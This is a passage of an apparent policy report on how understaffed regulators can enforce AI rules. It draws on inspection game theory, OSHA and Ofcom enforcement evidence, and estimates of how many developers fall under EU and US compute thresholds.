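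Suppose the office with 100 firms can make ten inspections a year and cannot tell beforehand which firms are violating. If it inspects at random, each firm faces a 10 percent risk and an expected sanction of 0.5, so a firm gains by violating however many others comply, and widespread violation is the only stable state. A firm complies if its risk is above 20 percent, so the office can instead keep up to just under 50 firms compliant by announcing that it will pick firms to inspect only from that group. If an inspection finds only half of violations, that maximum falls to just under 25.

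AI rules contain duties of both kinds. Anyone can see whether a developer has published a summary of its training data, and New York's office will know which developers have registered and which have missed a quarterly report. When the AI Office questioned companies in August that had not published a summary, it was pursuing a visible violation, and it could work through such cases in an announced order. It is much harder to see whether the summary is complete, whether the developer ran its safety tests as described, and whether it kept quiet about an incident.

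A low rate of known violations may then mean only that companies hide the rest well. Heyes (1994) describes firms that alter their operations or use idle capacity to pass an on-site inspection. The firms at the top of an announced list have the most reason to do this, so the office should still keep its inspection dates secret.

The office must also follow the order the first time it is tested. If the company at the top of the list violates and the office lets it go, perhaps because it has the best lawyers, every company below learns that the office won't keep to the order. But an order also helps protect the office against coordinated violations. Kleiman acknowledges in his car park example that all the commuters might agree to park illegally on the same day. Under a lottery, each would run only a small risk of a penalty. Under an order, those at the front know that they will be penalized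 while the others park free, so they have a strong reason to back out. AI developers are few and follow one another's conduct closely, so this protection may be worth having.

### Watching past offenders more closely

In 1988, Winston Harrington, who objected to severe but rarely used penalties, proposed another way to get more compliance from few inspections. Economists had noticed that many firms obeyed environmental rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small, a puzzle now known as the *Harrington paradox*. He argued that firms consider both the next fine and how the regulator will treat them afterwards.

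In his model, the regulator divides firms into two groups. It rarely inspects the first and imposes low fines, while it inspects the second often and fines violators heavily. A firm caught violating in the first group moves to the second, and a firm found complying in the second has some chance of moving back.

In Cason and Gangadharan's *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, firms in the first group face a 20 percent chance of inspection and a fine of 50, while firms in the second face a 50 percent chance and a fine of 300. Complying costs 200 per period. The expected fine in the second group is 150, so a firm that looked only one period ahead would violate there too. But a firm that complies there can return to the first group, where violating costs only 10 per period on average until an inspector catches it again.

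How much this matters depends on the chance of release. If the regulator releases 90 percent of the firms it inspects and finds compliant, complying in the second group costs a firm about 877 over time, while violating forever costs 1,500. Both figures give each period's costs 90 percent of the weight of the previous period's. If the regulator releases only 10 percent, complying costs about 1,737, which is more than violating, so the firm violates. A regulator that never releases firms from the second group can therefore get less compliance than one that does.

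Economists call this extra compliance *enforcement leverage*. With release at 90 percent, a firm spends about 31 percent of its time in the second group, where it complies, and the regulator inspects it in 29 percent of periods overall. If the regulator inspected every firm at that rate and always imposed the higher fine, the expected fine would be 88, and no firm with these costs would comply.

The result is still an odd sort of success. Firms with very low compliance costs always comply, and those with very high costs never do. Firms in between move back and forth between the two groups, violating while their records are good and complying while their records are bad. This might be tolerable for late paperwork, but it would be a poor way to enforce a rule against releasing a dangerous model, because firms with good records would violate the rule until an inspector caught them.

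Some economists have proposed harsher versions. One adds a third group, for habitual offenders, that firms can never leave. This can cut violations dramatically, but if inspectors sometimes record violations that did not happen, every firm eventually ends up in that group and the regulator has to inspect them all in every period. Another version checks a violator's past conduct. In tax experiments that Cason and Gangadharan cite, auditing cheats' earlier returns produced more compliance than auditing their next two years, because under the second approach people could cheat until they were audited and then comply until the extra audits ended. Environmental inspectors often cannot check past conduct because last year's emissions are gone, but an AI regulator could if developers had to keep their test results and training records.

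### Leverage with a fixed number of inspections

Harrington's regulator promises each firm in the second group a 50 percent chance of inspection, however many firms are in it. An office with a fixed staff cannot keep that promise if the group grows too large. The chance of inspection then falls for every firm in it, and the swamping problem returns.

Liu's *Controlling Pollution with Fixed Inspection Capacity* changes the rule for moving firms between groups. The regulator inspects a set number of firms from each group and places those with the highest emissions in the targeted group, so a firm's place depends on how its emissions compare with the others'. *Enforcement Leverage with Fixed Inspection Capacity* (Liu and Neilson, 2013) found in numerical simulations that about two thirds of inspections should go to the targeted group. Even a poor division between the groups could do better than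 treating all firms alike.

With 12 reviews a year and 120 companies, an office following this advice would spend eight reviews on the targeted group. If that group had 16 members, each would face a 50 percent chance of a review. The other 104 companies would share the remaining four reviews, giving each a chance of just under 4 percent.

The ranking also keeps the worst polluters in the targeted group even when every firm pollutes more, so each firm has a reason to be slightly cleaner than its rivals. Gilpatric, Vossler and Liu (2015), in *Using competition to stimulate regulatory compliance*, extend this contest to firms that differ from one another and test it in experiments. But the regulator needs a measure to rank firms by. A pollution inspector can measure emissions in tonnes, while an AI office has no comparable figure for how carefully a company tested its model. It could rank companies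 by late reports or unanswered questions, but they might then reply on time without testing their models any more carefully.

### How well the theory holds up

The Harrington paradox may be smaller than it looks. Norwegian inspectors visit firms less than once a year and seldom fine the violators they find, yet serious violations seem rare. Separating minor from serious violations explains most of this. Minor violations are common and draw little punishment, while serious ones are less common and carry a credible threat of harsh punishment. Ordinary deterrence theory predicts both rates. One country's records cannot settle the question for others, but they show how averaging over all violations can make enforcement against serious ones look weaker than it is.

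Even where the paradox is real, leverage is only one explanation. Another is what economists call regulatory dealing, in which an agency overlooks violations in one place in return for compliance in another. For example, a company with several plants might clean up the worst of them if the inspector went easy on the rest. The agency's leniency would then be a bargaining tool rather than a sign that industry had captured the agency. Such deals could appeal to an AI office that regulates the same few companies under many duties. They would be harder to keep where outsiders can go to court over the violations the office agreed to overlook.

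Laboratory tests partly support the theory of leverage. Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students at Purdue University each make 61 choices between complying and violating, under seven combinations of compliance cost and chance of release from the closely watched group. In that group, with a compliance cost of 200, the theory predicts that nobody violates when release is likely and everybody does when it is unlikely. The observed violation rates were 37 and 49 percent, a difference in the predicted direction but far smaller than predicted. Once participants had more experience, the gap widened, with rates of 29 and 47 percent.

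The students behaved as if they usually chose the better option but sometimes made mistakes, and made fewer when mistakes were expensive. Risk aversion did not explain the results. A penalty just large enough to make compliance the better option will therefore leave many violations, so a regulator should set penalties well above that level. Because the participants did not affect one another, the experiment tested leverage but not swamping.

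Baris and colleagues ran a laboratory game that, unlike the standard inspection game, also allowed companies a strategic form of non-compliance. The best predictor of whether a participant would comply in the next round was whether they were already complying. Firms may therefore comply more than the theory predicts out of habit, without considering which group they will land in.

Habit would make both stable states harder to leave. An industry that starts out compliant could stay that way through a year of weak enforcement, while one that starts out violating may not change even when given a good argument about expected fines. Baris and colleagues also found that compliance fell when the game was more complicated, and that framing the rules in moral terms partly offset the fall. None of the participants in these experiments had a legal department or a product worth billions of dollars, so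 the size of the effects is weak evidence about AI companies.

### The most capable developers or a random draw

The 35-person office from the earlier example can do 12 deep reviews a year, and each review finds only half of violations. Choosing at random from all 120 companies would not deter them, because the fine would have to exceed 20 times the gain from a violation and the office can collect at most ten times the gain. If the office reviews only the 12 most capable developers, a fine of just over twice the gain is enough to deter those 12.

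The random draw is fairer, and the office may learn more about the whole industry from it, but it deters less. But reviewing only 12 companies deters them more than is necessary with this fine. The office could announce a list of 30 and draw its 12 reviews from that. Each company would then face a 20 percent chance of detection, and a fine of just over five times the gain would deter it. The office could lengthen the list to almost 60, but the expected fine would then barely exceed the gain, and the Purdue students often violated when the margin was small.

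Capability is a sensible way to choose the first names if the most capable models can do the most harm. Their developers also have the means to comply, which is another reason to put them first under the ranking by Chassang and colleagues. The drawback is that the other 90 companies know they are off the list. Following Harrington's idea, the office could add a company for several years if a tip or a missed report reveals that it broke the rules, and remove one with a clean record to make room. The few developers whose models could do the most damage should probably stay on the list whatever their record, because a violation could do too much harm before anyone catches it.

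When a breach is easy to see, the office can enforce the duty against every company instead of only a few. Checking whether 120 companies have registered or published a document takes little time, and an announced order of sanctions can cover all of them.

It should do this early. *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* (Prieger, Kulick and Kleiman, 2016) concludes from a model that when an illegal market is about to become more profitable, enforcement achieves more before the market grows than afterwards. (A tobacco company's services arm paid for the study through a consultancy; neither had a say in the text.) The AI Office has had its powers for only four months, and the RAISE Act has not yet taken effect. A small office in New York can pursue all the companies that miss the first deadlines if there are only ten, but if it waits until 60 have missed several, each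 can cite the other 59 as an excuse.

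## What have small inspectorates achieved in other fields?

Economists have tested parts of this theory on older inspectorates, which for decades have had far too few staff to visit every site they regulate. Much of the best evidence comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces safety rules in factories, warehouses, nursing homes and other workplaces. OSHA and state agencies together cover about 8 million workplaces and can visit fewer than 1 percent of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024).

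OSHA now has 5.0 inspectors per million workers, the lowest ratio in at least 45 years, and would need 191 years to inspect every workplace once. Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz practitioner fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report* reports these figures from the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions. ASSP's *10 Facts About the State of Workplace Safety in the US* gives the time needed as 186 years in 2023 and 84 years when the federation published its first report about 35 years ago.

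One visit every 191 years means that about 0.5 percent of workplaces are inspected each year. OSHA has treated a $40,000 fine as large enough to announce to the press. Even if every inspection found every violation, a fine of that size would deter only violations worth less than about $210 a year to the employer. By that calculation, few employers would have a financial reason to obey.

But about half of federal and state OSHA inspections follow a complaint or an accident, according to *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine's (2012) testimony to a congressional subcommittee. OSHA is therefore likely to visit a dangerous factory much sooner than a safe office.

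### What one inspection changes

It is hard to tell whether an inspection makes a workplace safer. Inspectors often go where someone has just been hurt, so the workplaces they visit have more injuries than others. Injuries also tend to fall after a sudden rise, whether or not an inspector comes. Inspections can also raise the number of reported injuries, because inspectors make employers keep proper records. In the late 1980s OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

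Between 1996 and 2006, California's state agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect, which made a better test possible. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), the study behind the testimony, compared 409 of these firms with 409 others of similar size in the same industry and region. It counted injuries using insurance claims, and an inspection gives employers no new reason to record those differently. Injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4 percent relative to the others, and the cost of injuries by 26 percent. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied.

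Inspections did not visibly harm the firms. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6 percent of the others. The estimate for sales is imprecise and is compatible with anything from a fall of 8.4 percent to a rise of 8.8 percent.

Levine estimates that one inspection saves very roughly $230,000 in medical costs and lost earnings over five years, assuming that all injury costs fall by 26 percent. If they fell only as much as the number of injuries did, the savings would be about $85,000. Both figures are far above the roughly $3,400 that a comparable federal inspection cost OSHA.

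The study is weaker than a reader would expect from its title, because the researchers had to pick the comparison firms themselves. The agency chose the inspected firms at random, but the researchers did not have the list it drew them from. A review by the US Department of Labor therefore rates the evidence as moderate. Some of the comparison firms may have been on the agency's list for an inspection that never took place.

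A federal programme allowed a stricter test. Each year OSHA asked between 60,000 and 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries for their injury figures. It put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on one list and the next 7,000 on another. Each local office then stated how many workplaces it could inspect, and a computer picked that many at random. OSHA did not tell workplaces they were on a list until an inspector arrived unannounced, according to the appendix to *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023).

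Johnson and colleagues found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 percent. They counted an injury as serious if the worker missed at least a day of work. But the analysis they had committed to in advance gave a weaker result. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports a fall of 4 percent over four years at the workplaces that OSHA actually inspected. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time, just above the usual 5 percent cutoff for statistical significance.

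Later inspections probably explain part of the gap. Of the workplaces not drawn in a given year, 24 percent were inspected within the next three years, which makes the two groups more alike and the effect look smaller. The 4 percent figure is not adjusted for this. The true effect is therefore probably closer to 9 percent than to zero, but the trial supports the 9 percent figure less strongly than the abstract suggests.

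Neither study measured whether the threat of an inspection made other workplaces safer. If it didn't, inspections at OSHA's present rate would barely change the national number of injuries. If OSHA visits 0.5 percent of workplaces a year and each visit reduces injuries for five years, about 2.6 percent of workplaces are benefiting at any time. A 9 percent fall in injuries at those workplaces would lower the national number by about a quarter of 1 percent, or somewhat more because OSHA prioritises dangerous sites. To achieve more with the same staff, an inspectorate has to choose its visits better or influence workplaces it never visits.

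Averages are also a poor guide to any one company. In November 2025 a trench collapse killed a worker at Revoli Construction in Massachusetts, more than 25 years after OSHA first cited the firm for unsafe excavation, according to Work-Bites' *One Worker Dies Every 1 Hr 45 Min*.

### Choosing whom to inspect

Extra inspections can achieve little when the regulator doesn't choose which plants receive them. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in India in which researchers worked with an environmental regulator to double the rate of inspections at a group of industrial plants. The regulator kept making its usual visits, and the researchers assigned the additional ones at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

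The likely reason is that the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's own visits did. The regulator concentrated its own visits on the plants it suspected. Half of all plants had fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might have ten. Duflo and colleagues modelled these choices and used the model to simulate other policies. In the simulations, an inspection the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as a random one.

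That threefold advantage comes from a model rather than a direct comparison, but the experiment's own result supports it. The result is also a strong reason not to apply inspection theory too literally. The theory recommends random inspections because companies cannot predict them, but in India random selection mostly sent inspectors to plants where they had little to find.

The regulator chose well even though, according to Duflo and colleagues, it had poor information on pollution. They conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. For an office with 12 reviews a year, one official who follows up tips and notices odd answers could therefore be more useful than several extra reviews chosen at random.

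OSHA's federal programme relied on past injury rates instead of inspectors' judgement. These rates were a fairly crude guide, because a workplace that had a terrible year may have been unlucky, and its injuries will probably fall even without an inspection. Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to predict how many injuries each workplace on the lists would have and how many an inspection would prevent. They then calculated what OSHA would have achieved by sending the same number of inspectors to the workplaces that ranked highest on each prediction.

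Ranking workplaces by preventable injuries would have averted up to twice as many injuries as OSHA's actual programme. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, in The Regulatory Review, estimates that over the decade this could have meant up to 16,000 fewer injured workers and nearly $1 billion in benefits. Ranking by expected injuries did almost as well, so an inspectorate that can predict where harm will occur may not need to know where its visits work best. The gains were similar when the rankings used only data that OSHA would have had at the time.

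No agency had tried these rankings in practice, and employers might have responded to them by reporting fewer injuries. Still, the study suggests a way to combine targeting with random selection. OSHA chose workplaces at random from a list of dangerous ones, so few visits went to places with nothing to fix. The random selection also left similar workplaces uninspected, and comparing the two groups provided the evidence for improving the list.

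The list of 30 companies from which an AI office could draw its 12 reviews would work much like OSHA's, except that the office would announce it. OSHA's secrecy helped inspectors see workplaces as they normally were, but an employer that does not know it is on a list has no reason to improve before an inspection.

### What publicity adds

In 2009 OSHA adopted a policy of issuing a press release whenever it fined an employer above a set amount, $40,000 or $45,000 depending on the region. It sent the releases to local news outlets and trade publications but did not announce the policy itself. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cut-off as a natural experiment. Where the cut-off was $40,000, an employer fined $41,000 was probably much like one fined $39,000, but was more likely to appear in the newspaper. Johnson compared what inspectors later found at other workplaces in the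 same industry near employers fined just above and just below the cut-off.

OSHA did not follow its rule strictly, so a fine above the cut-off raised the chance of a press release by only about 24 percentage points. Inspections of workplaces within 5 kilometres found 0.40 fewer violations on average when the fine was above the cut-off. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of an actual press release, about 1.7 fewer violations. That is a 73 percent drop from the usual 2.3.

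| Distance from the fined employer | Fewer violations per inspection | Usual number | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 km | 1.68 | 2.3 | 73% |
| Within 10 km | 0.84 | 2.3 | 37% |
| Within 25 km | 0.81 | 2.2 | 37% |
| Within 50 km | 0.66 | 2.2 | 30% |

The 73 percent fall in violations is a rough estimate, with a margin of error that runs from about 20 percent to 100 percent. The figure for 50 kilometres is based on many more inspections, and its range is about 8 to 52 percent. The effect was still visible in the third year after the fine.

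Johnson's best-known result is that one press release deterred as many violations as 210 inspections. He told Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) that the figure depends on some assumptions, and that OSHA makes about 311 inspections of similar workplaces within 50 kilometres after a release. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) adds that a typical inspection leads to 48 percent fewer violations at the next inspection of the same site. A press release that cuts violations by 30 percent is therefore equivalent to about 0.6 of an inspection at each site. Multiplying that by 311 gives a little under 200, close to Johnson's 210.

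The figure of 210 is large because each fined employer has hundreds of similar neighbours. If a dozen AI developers followed one another's news as closely, and each reacted as strongly, a press release about one of them would have the same effect as about seven inspections of the other eleven. That would still be a lot for an office that carries out 12 reviews a year. The effect could be far larger among thousands of employers that use recruitment software, provided they heard about the case and thought it applied to them.

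In counties where unions were strong, each press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations per inspection within 10 kilometres, but releases had no measurable effect where unions were weak. The most likely explanation is that bad publicity gives workers an argument to use against their employer, and unions give them the means to press it. Releases also had more effect where the main newspaper was a small local one, which was more likely to run the story.

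Few AI developers face a strong union. Their customers, investors or staff might apply the same pressure, but Johnson's study has no evidence on this. Publicity is also likely to achieve little when none of these groups cares about the violation, such as an incomplete form.

In terms of deterrence theory, a press release adds a loss of reputation to the fine and reminds other companies that inspections happen. It does not replace inspections, because a regulator has to find violations before it can publicize them. Every release that Johnson studied followed a case in which an inspector had found violations serious enough for a large fine.

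### Ofcom and 100,000 online services

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has an even harder task than OSHA. It enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires online services to assess and reduce the risk that users will encounter illegal content, and to protect children. SCL's *Ofcom sets out online safety priorities and roadmap* (2026) notes that the Act covers more than 100,000 services and 130 priority offences, so Ofcom has to choose where to focus. The first duties took effect in March 2025.

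Ofcom ranks services by size, because large platforms reach so many people, and by risk, because some small services are unusually dangerous. On 1 April 2026, Ofcom formally demanded the latest risk assessments for more than 40 of the largest and highest-risk services, over 70 documents in all, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications issued formal information requests to more than 30 providers* (2026). That is about one service in 2,500. The other services must still assess their risks, but this check did not cover them.

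For smaller services, Ofcom runs programmes that each deal with one kind of harm. On 9 September 2026, it opened one on intimate images shared without consent on adult and messaging services. Ofcom wants these services to use hash matching or an alternative. Hash matching compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with the fingerprints of known images. Ofcom contacted 25 services it considered high-risk. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* reports that several are adopting hash matching and several others have blocked British users. Ofcom then opened its first investigations under the programme and plans to move on to smaller high-risk services.

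This is close to the announced order of sanctions that Kleiman recommends. Asking for one specific change also saves staff time, because an official can check whether a service uses hash matching much faster than whether it is safe in general.

By October 2025 Ofcom had opened 21 investigations covering 69 sites and apps, according to SCL's *Ofcom issues update on Online Safety Act investigations* (2025). GRC Report's *Ofcom Sets Out Enforcement Approach as UK Online Safety Regime Takes Hold* states that a year later Ofcom's investigations had involved more than 100 services over 18 months, and it had imposed more than £6 million in fines. At that rate, if Ofcom chose at random from the services that the Online Safety Act covers, each would be investigated about once every 1,500 years. The fines come to roughly £60 per covered service.

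Ofcom has imposed large fines on individual providers, including £1.35 million on 8579 LLC for failing to check its users' ages properly, according to the regulator's *Online Safety industry bulletin* (2026). Other providers do not answer Ofcom's formal demands for information. When Reply Buzzer Ltd failed to respond to one, Ofcom widened its investigation to include that failure, according to its *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content*.

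Ofcom's achievements are harder to measure. The OSHA studies compare injuries at similar workplaces with and without an inspection, but nobody has shown in the same way that British users encounter less illegal content because of Ofcom's work. Its record consists mostly of its own actions, such as opening investigations, and of changes that companies made afterwards, some of which they might have made anyway. Ofcom has closed some cases because the provider took steps to leave the UK market, which may protect people in the UK but does not necessarily make the service itself safer.

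Ofcom also argues that private pressure on a company can sometimes bring changes faster than a formal investigation, according to CADE's *Ofcom outlines broader enforcement priorities under UK Online Safety Act*. That is plausible, and a regulator overseeing so many services has good reason to prefer the faster method. But other companies may never hear about it. Johnson found large effects on employers that OSHA had not visited, and those effects depended on news of the fine. A small regulator that settles most matters in private loses much of this effect on other companies.

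### Where AI differs

OSHA could build its lists because every employer counts injuries in roughly the same way. Without an inspection, a workplace in the federal trial would have had about 27 serious injuries over five years, enough to rank it against others and to notice an improvement. AI regulators have no comparable count, because serious incidents at AI developers are few and companies may disagree about what to include. If reports increase after New York's reporting duties begin in January 2027, that may mean only that developers have started to keep better records, as American factories did in the 1980s.

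The small number of developers makes it even harder to measure whether reviews prevent harm. The federal OSHA trial followed 13,251 workplaces, and its result still fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. An office that oversees a dozen developers could review them for decades without learning from its own results whether the reviews prevent harm. It will have to judge the reviews by indirect signs, such as whether reviewers find problems that the company had missed or concealed.

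OSHA's inspections are also routine. An inspector walks through the site looking for hazards and discusses any violations with the managers. The average inspection costs OSHA about $3,400. If an AI official costs $150,000 a year, a deep review that takes 1.5 staff-years costs $225,000, about as much as 66 OSHA inspections. Picking the wrong target is therefore far more expensive for an AI office. Checks as narrow as Ofcom's on hash matching would cost less, but they only work for duties that officials can reduce to a simple question.

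Technology changes slowly in most of the workplaces that OSHA visits. A machine guard protects workers for years, which may help explain why the Californian improvements lasted. Johnson and colleagues could also use records from 2001 to 2006 to predict well which workplaces OSHA should visit between 2007 and 2010. But AI developers replace their models within months, so test results for one model may be a poor guide to the next. Reviews of practices that outlast a model, such as how a company secures its systems or decides to delay a release, could have more lasting effects.

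The field evidence therefore applies best to the many organisations that only use AI. Employers that screen job applicants with software are numerous and fairly similar, and an inspector could compare how often each rejects different groups of applicants. The national authorities that will supervise these employers in the EU can borrow from OSHA, for example by drawing names at random from a list of the riskiest users. An office has less need to choose among the few companies that build the most capable models, because it can review all of them. Nuclear power, where government inspectors work at the plant, may be a closer comparison for these companies.

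## How many AI developers must be watched?

Legislators largely decide how many developers an AI office must watch when they choose whom a statute covers. Most laws on advanced models base coverage on *training compute*, the number of computing operations used to train a model. It is easier to measure than most other inputs, and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable.

The EU has two thresholds. The AI Office treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable*. Its developer must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The second threshold is a hundred times higher, at 10²⁵ operations. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, a model whose training exceeded it is presumed to have "high impact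 capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. Its developer must also notify the AI Office, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can classify an equally capable model below the second threshold as posing systemic risk too.

The New York and California laws cover developers of models that use more than 10²⁶ training operations. New York includes any later fine-tuning or other major changes by the developer in that total, and it covers companies based elsewhere if their models operate even partly in the state, according to the National Law Review. Every developer above the threshold must publish a basic report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers must also register, file risk summaries and publish a safety framework. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than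 $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory inside a large group qualifies. But a start-up funded by investors, with little revenue, could train a very capable model without having to register.

### How many companies each threshold catches

The best public count is for the 10²⁵ threshold. By mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research group, had identified 33 models that probably exceeded it. These models came from 12 developers, and 19 of the models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

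These are estimates, because many developers do not publish their training compute. Where it could, Epoch AI calculated compute from the size of the model and its training data, or from the hardware and training time. For many other models, it inferred compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Another 22 models were probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not rule out that they were above it.

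The AI Office may not have to watch all 12 developers. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary code that helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act, lists only five of them as signatories (Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI). Yet the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that most developers of the most advanced models have signed. Both can be true if some of the other seven, which include Huawei, ByteDance and Saudi Aramco, do not offer these models in the EU.

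In mid-2025, Epoch AI's list had only two models above 10²⁶, xAI's Grok-3 and, much less certainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. At the end of July 2026, Schwab and colleagues found no developer based outside the US and China above that threshold. Both findings rely on outside estimates. Forecasts from 2025 put the number of models above the threshold at 24 to 30 by the start of 2027. At the ratio on Epoch AI's list, 2.75 models per developer, that would be nine to eleven companies, and fewer would have enough revenue to count as large. New York will soon have an actual count of large developers, because they must register by 1 January.

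The 10²³ threshold covers many more companies, but the lists are incomplete. Kroet (2025) reported 26 first signatories of the code, while the Commission's list of September 2026 has 21, plus xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security. In August 2026, the AI Office asked more than 30 companies about missing training-data summaries, according to Mondaq. If none of those had signed the code, the two groups total at least 50 companies. The minimum would be somewhat lower if Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) is right that "more than thirty" also includes the companies that received questions about safety.

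The true number is probably higher. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP in May 2025. At 2.75 models per developer, that would be nearly 120 developers, although smaller developers may average a different number of models and some developers don't sell in Europe.

| Rule | Threshold | Companies | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
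| EU, general-purpose models | 10²³ operations, and generates language, images or video | About 50 to 120 | Estimate from signatories, Commission letters and model counts |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | 5 to 12 in mid-2025, probably more now | Estimate from Epoch AI's list and the code's signatories |
| New York and California, frontier developers | 10²⁶ operations | About 9 to 11 by January 2027 | Estimate from forecasts |
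| New York and California, large frontier developers | The same, and revenue above $500 million | Fewer than 9 to 11 | New York's register will show |

The dozen developers in the earlier examples are therefore a fair stand-in for those with the heaviest duties, and the 120 companies for everyone who makes a general-purpose model in the EU.

### High-risk systems and the national authorities

The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems apply according to what a system is for, regardless of compute. The eight fields that come under the rules in December 2027 include recruitment, credit, education, law enforcement, migration and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines*. The rules extend on 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

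The best-known official estimate comes from the Commission's impact assessment, which assumed that about 10 percent of AI systems would be high-risk. A share of systems is little help in estimating the number of companies. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, disputed the figure and asked for a new assessment, arguing that the definitions were broad enough to include basic software. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), a study of the draft law, classed 18 percent of systems as high-risk and 42 percent as low-risk, leaving 40 percent in neither class. A later study, appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business Safe Bets*, also urged the EU to revisit the 10 percent assumption.

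If companies in one country use 50,000 AI systems, 5,000 are high-risk on the Commission's figure, 9,000 on appliedAI's, and 29,000 if all the unclassified systems count too. If each inspection takes 12 person-weeks, an authority with ten inspectors who spend half their time on inspections can complete about 18 a year. That covers 0.4 percent of high-risk systems on the lowest count and 0.06 percent on the highest. The dispute over the number of high-risk systems matters a great deal to companies that may have to pay for compliance, but an inspector is unlikely to visit them on any of these counts.

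Authorities can do better by starting with the companies that make the systems, because thousands of employers may use the same recruitment program, and a flaw in it affects them all. National authorities can obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. To find employers that ignore the provider's instructions, authorities will depend mostly on complaints, because the provider's materials won't reveal them.

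The number will also start low and then grow. Legal 500 explains that a system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. Companies can launch early to gain this exemption. Some systems in the eight fields are exempt because they perform only a narrow or preparatory task, but their providers must document that judgement and register the system. Authorities can use the register to check at random whether providers are using this exception honestly.

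It is less clear who would do the checking. The Act requires each member state to name two kinds of authority, one to police the market and one to supervise the bodies that certify products. On 17 June 2026, ten months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, counted nine member states that had named both. Twelve had partly done so or had a proposal pending, and six, including Austria, Belgium and Greece, had named neither. In April, three of the eight contact points on the Commission's list were awaiting final adoption, and the list omitted Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, which the institute counts as having named both.

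Naming an authority does not ensure that it can do its job. Ireland divided the task among 15 existing bodies, and a Dutch draft law names ten. This lets people who know banks oversee AI in banking, but it may leave each body with only one or two people who know AI. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, said in 2025 that most member states were "almost broke" and were losing AI experts to companies that pay far more, according to PYMNTS's *EU Member States Face Funding Shortages to Enforce AI Act*.

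### What changes the number of developers

A fixed compute threshold covers more developers each year because training compute keeps growing. The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. At 4.5 times a year, a tenfold increase takes about 18 months. A developer that uses a tenth as much compute as the leader and grows at the same pace will cross any fixed threshold about 18 months after the leader does, and one that uses a hundredth as much will cross it about three years after.

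LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists three developments that undermine compute thresholds: more efficient training, distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and reinforcement learning. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Pinsent Masons that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that developers can reach frontier capabilities with less compute.

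A developer that does this may stay below the threshold with a model as capable as those above it. The Commission can still designate the model, but someone first has to notice and test it, which is harder than reading a notification. The Commission has not treated preparing for this work as urgent. In an internal note from early 2026, it prioritised a review of the compute threshold but "de-prioritised" the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

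The number of regulated companies could be far higher if it includes those that modify other developers' models. Epoch AI counts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B once, however many versions others have made of it, and expects the EU to do roughly the same unless a modification significantly changes the risk. The total then depends on how officials interpret "significantly". If they count minor changes in risk, the rules could cover hundreds of small firms that have never trained a model from scratch, but a higher threshold would let a company remove a model's safeguards without becoming responsible for the result.

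Open-weight releases, in which a developer publishes the trained model for anyone to download, are harder to oversee. Each release adds at most one developer to the office's list, but the office has no record of who runs or alters the copies. The AI Office can make a developer withdraw a model from the market, but this does little about copies already downloaded. An office therefore has to do most of its checking of these models before release.

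### Forecasts of models above a fixed threshold

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. It starts from the total computing power that companies will use for AI, which it assumes will grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with the lower one weighted three times as heavily. The paper also assumes that 40 percent of the total goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

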